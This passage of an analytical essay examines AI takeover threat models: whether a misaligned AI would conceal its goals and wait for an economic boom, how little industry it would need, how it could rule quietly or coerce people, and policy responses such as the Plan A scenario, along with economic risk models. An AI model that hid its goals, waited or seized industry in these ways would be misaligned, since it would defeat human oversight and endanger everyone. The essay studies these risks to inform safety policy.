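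Carlsmith adds that a takeover by many AI systems might leave each with a small share of the gains, or none. An AI in this position could also stop hiding and offer people honest work in return for some resources. That would give people growth without a secret build-up.

### How much industry would it have to inherit?

Some writers on AI risk think that an AI far more capable than people would need very little human industry. It could earn or steal money, break into most computers, and pay, persuade or threaten people into helping it. If the economy then collapsed, the AI could start again from a few robots and some solar-powered chips, since homes and data centres contain enormous numbers of chips and solar panels last for decades. Today's supply chains are complicated partly to keep costs low, and an AI with plenty of time could use simpler, slower methods that no company would choose.

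The opposing view is that robots, chips and power stations all depend on a working economy. Without people, the electricity grid might fail within days, and most of the AI's computers would stop. A few surviving robots would have to find or make every spare part. New technology that avoided long supply chains would take time to develop, because even a brilliant designer has to run experiments. On this view, an AI that disrupted the economy badly enough to disempower people would also cut off its own growth.

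Both views may be right about different things. Someone who stresses supply chains can accept that an AI with its own solar power could eventually rebuild, slowly and with difficulty. The remaining dispute is over how long that would take and how likely the AI would be to survive it. Starting with a base a thousand times smaller would delay the AI by about ten years if machines doubled every year, and by about fifty if they doubled every five years. That delay would matter little to an AI that cared about the next million years, but it might worry that a single fault could destroy its few remaining machines. Inheriting a large industry would reduce that risk.

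Cotra and Lee disagree along similar lines. Cotra thinks AI might reach self-sufficiency without large numbers of robots, by directing people in laboratories to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably find such a route, but he thinks it might take decades. He notes that aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

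Lee also thinks that an AI could run a whole society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, if people put up with it. That would let an AI take power early and still have a build-out, as in *AI 2027*. An early takeover rules out a shared boom only if it is openly violent or wrecks the economy.

If an AI needs only a small base to start from, it might attack as soon as it is far more capable than people. There would be no long boom or shared build-out, and most of the growth would come after people had lost control. Premise 1 would be weaker, because the AI could build its large base itself. If supply chains are essential, the AI would have to keep the economy running, either by waiting or by ruling quietly. The one-process claim is most plausible in that case, and people would have years in which they could still refuse to cooperate.

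### How patient are today's models?

Researchers have begun to measure whether language models prefer rewards now or later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. They also told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, or to play a role such as a finance minister. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini changed their choices much in the direction the prompts called for. Some of the others gave the same answer every time, and some answered almost at random. When told to act as an AI, the two responsive models favoured later rewards.

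That last result may only reflect what the models learned about how an AI should answer, so its relevance to a waiting AI is uncertain. The sums were tiny, the models would never receive the money, and newer models have since replaced those in the study.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that language models discount future rewards three to eight times less steeply than people. The usual formula for their questionnaire values a reward *A* that arrives after *D* days at *A*/(1 + *kD*) today, where *k* measures impatience. The human *k* of about 0.013 makes $100 in 100 days worth about $43 now, while the models' *k* values would make it worth roughly $70 to $86.

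This patience was unstable. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, a small model became more impatient and a somewhat larger one became more patient. They also offered 30 models either $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. In some cases they set a deadline of one to five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on the order in which the options appeared. Only leading commercial models, such as the Claude family and GPT-5.4, got 95% to 100% right, and the smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that broke down over longer periods.

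Rios-Sialer and colleagues also made Qwen's answers more or less patient by altering the model's internal activity as it ran. At the best setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. They tested the method in depth on only one small model and one financial task. If it worked on larger models, developers might be able to monitor or adjust an AI's patience.

Neither study tested whether a model would put off acting on a hidden goal, and a model with any goal, good or bad, could give a patient answer about money. Both studies suggest that a model's patience can change with the wording of a question, which matters because companies run many copies of the same model. Suppose each of 1,000 copies had a 0.1% chance per year of acting too soon. If the chances were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one copy did so within a year. A misaligned AI might therefore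 have good reasons to wait for the build-out and still give itself away, because staying hidden would require every copy to keep waiting.

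## Could people keep the growth and hold back the dangerous part?

Some of the machines built in a boom would be more useful to a misaligned AI than others. A power plant that needs human technicians every month, or that people can reliably shut down, supplies as much electricity as any other but would be much less useful to an AI that wants to do without people. People might therefore accept somewhat less growth in exchange for safer machines. How much growth they would lose depends on what they restrict. If the same factories produce both prosperity and the AI's resource base, slowing one also slows the other. Delaying robot factories by a year, for example, would also delay cheaper homes by a year.

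### What each restriction would cost

Governments could reserve some essential jobs for people, such as making parts for lithography machines. By Binder's reasoning about weak links, an economy in which people still did one task in 20 could grow about twentyfold before it ran short of labour. If it doubled every year, it would reach that limit in a little over four years. The rule would barely slow growth until then, but would slow it greatly afterwards, because growth would depend on how fast people's own work improved. Reserving one task in 100 would postpone the limit to between six and seven years, but an AI could more easily bribe or coerce the smaller group of people who did that work.

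RAND has estimated the cost of a related restriction, limiting AI to tools rather than independent agents. In its simulations of 2025 to 2045, economies with agents grew 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average and ended nearly four times larger than those with only tools. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make them only about twice as large after 20 years, so a few simulations with very fast growth probably account for the rest of the difference. The simulations with agents also assume that people have solved safety and alignment, so the estimate shows what people would give up if their caution turned out to be unnecessary.

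Letting AI do office work while keeping it out of factories would also require a deliberate rule. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot too, since jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and physical prediction.

Another option is to cap how fast machines multiply. A limit of one doubling a year would not reduce growth until the economy could grow faster than that. If robot-run industries could double every eight months, as in the slower of Binder's estimates for methods that suit robots, output after five years would be 32 times its starting level with the cap and about 180 times without it. The capped economy would reach the 32-fold level 20 months later than the uncapped one.

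As the earlier example showed, giving people half of output leaves the build-out two to two and a half years behind after five years. People would like this restriction best, but an economy eight times the size of today's would still be a very large resource base.

Off switches are cheap to install, but using them would mean losing whatever the machines were producing, and that loss would grow with the boom. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the equipment for checking what a data centre is doing adds 0.1% to 1% to the centre's cost. Remote off switches might cost about as much.

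### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, combines several of these restrictions in a scenario called Plan A. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. They ban the rapid "intelligence explosion" that could follow if AI systems did AI research and kept speeding it up. They also require companies to publish how they train their models, which helps others catch up, and they keep new construction reversible so that a broken agreement would not leave the world in more danger than before.

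*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how two countries that distrust each other could enforce this. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre that both sides audit. The team estimates that governments could trace about 98.5% of existing chips. Both countries would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability together. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as good as the best human experts, and spend years using those systems to work on alignment.

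The rules for industry, quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, are looser. Countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that the others can monitor, and they let the production of robots and computing grow at most fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips, over 300 times the world's total in January 2026. Companies want more, so a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. That is nearly seven times what Binder expects the robot to cost, which suggests that the cap holds back a lot of output.

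By Epoch's figures, however, the robot cap might have no effect in 2032. Denain and Rivière thought factories worldwide might plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. For the cap to matter so soon, robots would have to be building robots on a large scale, or the cap would have to count many simpler machines as robots.

The economy still roughly doubles every year because the plan limits how capable AI becomes much more strictly than how many copies people run. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if AI progress stopped today, existing models would change the economy over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did. An AI as good as a top expert in every profession would do far more, since it would work faster and more cheaply than a person, and the number of copies could double once or twice a year. In the scenario, American output grows by about 85%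 a year from 2032 or 2033, and countries use tradable computing permits to cap growth at one doubling a year.

"We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the scenario, world output rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have paid work. Everyone else is supported by a "citizen's dividend", which according to Alexander starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for the falling price of most goods.

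Plan A therefore lets people build most of what a misaligned AI would want, but tries to stop any AI from commanding it. It does this by limiting AI systems to a level of ability that people can still control and by making the new industry easy to destroy. If it succeeds, the fourth premise, that an AI could later command the resource base, is false.

Alexander also explains why the plan doesn't aim for slower growth. He argues that agreements break down over time. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had been suspended by 2023 and expired in 2026. Hidden chips might be enough to build dangerous AI after a decade or so. He wants to get the benefits of the agreement before either happens. Growth would also help preserve the deal, because the dividend would give voters a reason to support it.

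As the boom went on, the restrictions might have to extend to ordinary goods. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander denies that the plan requires mass surveillance. But he says that if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, governments might need to cap it or redesign the chips so that nobody could train AI on them.

### The argument over dry tinder

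The most serious criticism of Plan A is that the later its agreement collapsed, the more dangerous the collapse would be. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the plan to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with wooden structures to study and guide the fire. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 25 times faster if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year might take two weeks in 2033 and a day in 2040.

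The plan would put each country's new data centres where the other can destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Davidson doubts that either government would carry out the strike. Robots could quickly rebuild the data centres, so the strike would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here discourage the strike on which the agreement depends. A president who was no longer sure that AI was dangerous would have to accept a certain economic disaster to prevent one that might never happen.

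Davidson would rather start by banning new chip factories and data centres and letting software improve slowly. If that proved too cautious, governments could add hardware later, but they would find it very hard to destroy hardware that people had come to depend on. He admits that ideas for better software are harder to contain than factories, and that better software may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. He also thinks his objection to Plan A matters less to someone who expects an ordinary intelligence explosion to kill everyone, and he is sympathetic to the plan overall.

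On his argument, the extra machines would make things worse even if the dangerous AI came into existence only after the agreement failed.

The *Plan A by AI 2040* review disagrees that speed is the main cause of danger. Its reviewer thinks the risk depends more on how much people know about alignment when the explosion starts, and that each year of the agreement would add to that knowledge. The reviewer worries more about negotiating the robot cap, because a cap based on population would reduce China's lead and America would object to one based on how many robots each country already had. The reviewer also expects growth of 30% to 60% a year, not 80%.

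In the LessWrong discussion of the scenario, a reader suggested dismantling the entire chip supply chain. A writer from the AI Futures Project called this "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but worried about secret projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would stay far behind the open ones in Plan A, but might get ahead of everybody in a world with few chips.

The reader replied that a secretly built AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could take over a huge existing robot economy. Without that economy, the AI would have to build robots and drones where others could see and bomb them. Both arguments have merit, and which matters more depends on whether dangerous AI or heavy industry takes longer to build. If industry takes longer, as Lee expects, people gain more safety from having less of it within an AI's reach.

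Others object to the plan as a whole. thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects many of their responses. Nate Soares calls Plan A the best concrete picture of a good future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written, because he thinks people and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He hopes an attempt at it would persuade leaders to shut down AI development completely. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he doesn't know where to start. Another forum post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has a lot on making computing visible to governments but no procedures for deciding what they should then do.

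Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if governments carried out Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be about 15%, though he thinks every alternative is worse. The team estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like Plan A will happen.

### What competitors would do

Any restriction that slows growth gives an advantage to whoever refuses it. Binder, interviewed by Forethought, expects an automated economy to double about once a year even under heavy regulation, and thinks competition would make it hard to choose low growth for long. Even a small country could catch up with the rest of the world if all the others held back. In his simple model, an automated sector that received 0.1% of existing output a year caught up with the whole economy in twelve and a half years, and a country with 1% of world output could fund such a sector by investing a tenth of its income.

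Even a modest difference in growth rates compounds into a large gap. In Alexander's example, America grows by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, America's economy is about nine times larger relative to China's than it was at the start. This is why Plan A has both countries accept the same kinds of limits. A shared cap makes everyone poorer than they could have been, but it need not change which country is ahead.

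The argument from competition assumes that a holdout can get the necessary equipment. This assumption is weak for advanced chips, because only ASML makes the machines that print them, but more plausible for ordinary robots and steelworks. An agreement on chips would therefore be easier to keep than one on factories in general.

An AI company that paused on its own would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its competitors could carry on, and a pause in training new models would leave the physical build-out unchanged. The pause might still be worthwhile if the company used it to find a serious flaw in its models.

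### How much danger would growth be worth?

Economists have tried to work out how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for growth. In the simplest model in Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), people can use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. They choose how many years, *T*, to use it. When they stop, the danger ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

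Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Suppose first that every 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount to welfare, however rich people already are. Welfare is then 6 + 0.1*T* after *T* years. Another year of AI adds 0.1 to it and brings a 1% chance of losing all of it, so people should stop when

0.1 = 0.01 × (6 + 0.1*T*),

which gives *T* = 40. They would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but would have run a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster as people get richer, the answer changes completely. With a common formula for this, they should stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% risk.

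Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, assume, more bleakly, that people can't have explosive growth and keep control. Slow human decisions would hold the economy back, so competition would push people to hand decisions over to AI. In their model, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if people stay in charge and by 5% to 40% if AI takes over. They then calculate the highest chance of immediate extinction that a planner acting for humanity would accept in return for the faster growth, if the planner discounts future welfare by 1% a year.

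| Growth after AI takes over | Risk accepted if each 1% of extra consumption is always worth the same | Risk accepted if extra consumption soon loses its value |
|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 21% | 4 in a million |
| 10% a year | 40% | 6 in a million |
| 30% a year | 69% | 7 in a million |

In the last column, welfare has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already so close to it that hardly any amount of wealth would justify a risk to their lives. But these figures depend heavily on where the ceiling and the floor are. They can be reproduced by assuming that life is worth nothing at a consumption of about a dollar a year, and that people now consume about 47,000 times that. If the level were a thousand dollars, the planner would accept a risk of about 0.7% for growth of 30%, which is still low but a thousand times the published figure.

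Growiec and Prettner's assumption that fast growth requires a takeover is also disputable. In Plan A, people keep control and the economy still grows by over 80% a year. If that is possible, the table compares only two of the choices people have.

Both calculations change if the danger depends on how much automated industry there is. In Jones's version the risk is 1% a year however large the economy gets. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and rises in proportion to the stock of machines, which grows by 10% a year like consumption, even the people who were willing to wait 40 years should stop after about four and a half. By then they would be only 55% richer and would have run a total risk of about 5%. Faster growth would let them gain more before stopping but would not let them continue for longer. If output and machines grew by 85% a year, as in Plan A, they should stop after a little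 over three years, when they would be nearly eight times as rich.

Stopping would also achieve less than it does in Jones's model, where the danger ends when people stop using the AI, because the robots and factories would remain. In the example with 10% growth, the yearly risk would have reached about 1.55%, and if it stayed at that level there would be an even chance of extinction within 45 years. To lower the risk, people would have to dismantle part of the industry or make sure that no AI could ever command it.

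Growth could also pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner describe earlier work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which the yearly risk rises with consumption but falls with spending on protection. As people get richer, they care more about staying alive and can afford more protection, so the risk rises at first but later declines. That decline depends on people noticing the danger and still being able to direct the spending. Growiec and Prettner find that if an AI with fixed goals ran the economy and ignored the risk, extinction would eventually be certain, even if each doubling of consumption added only a fixed amount to the yearly risk.
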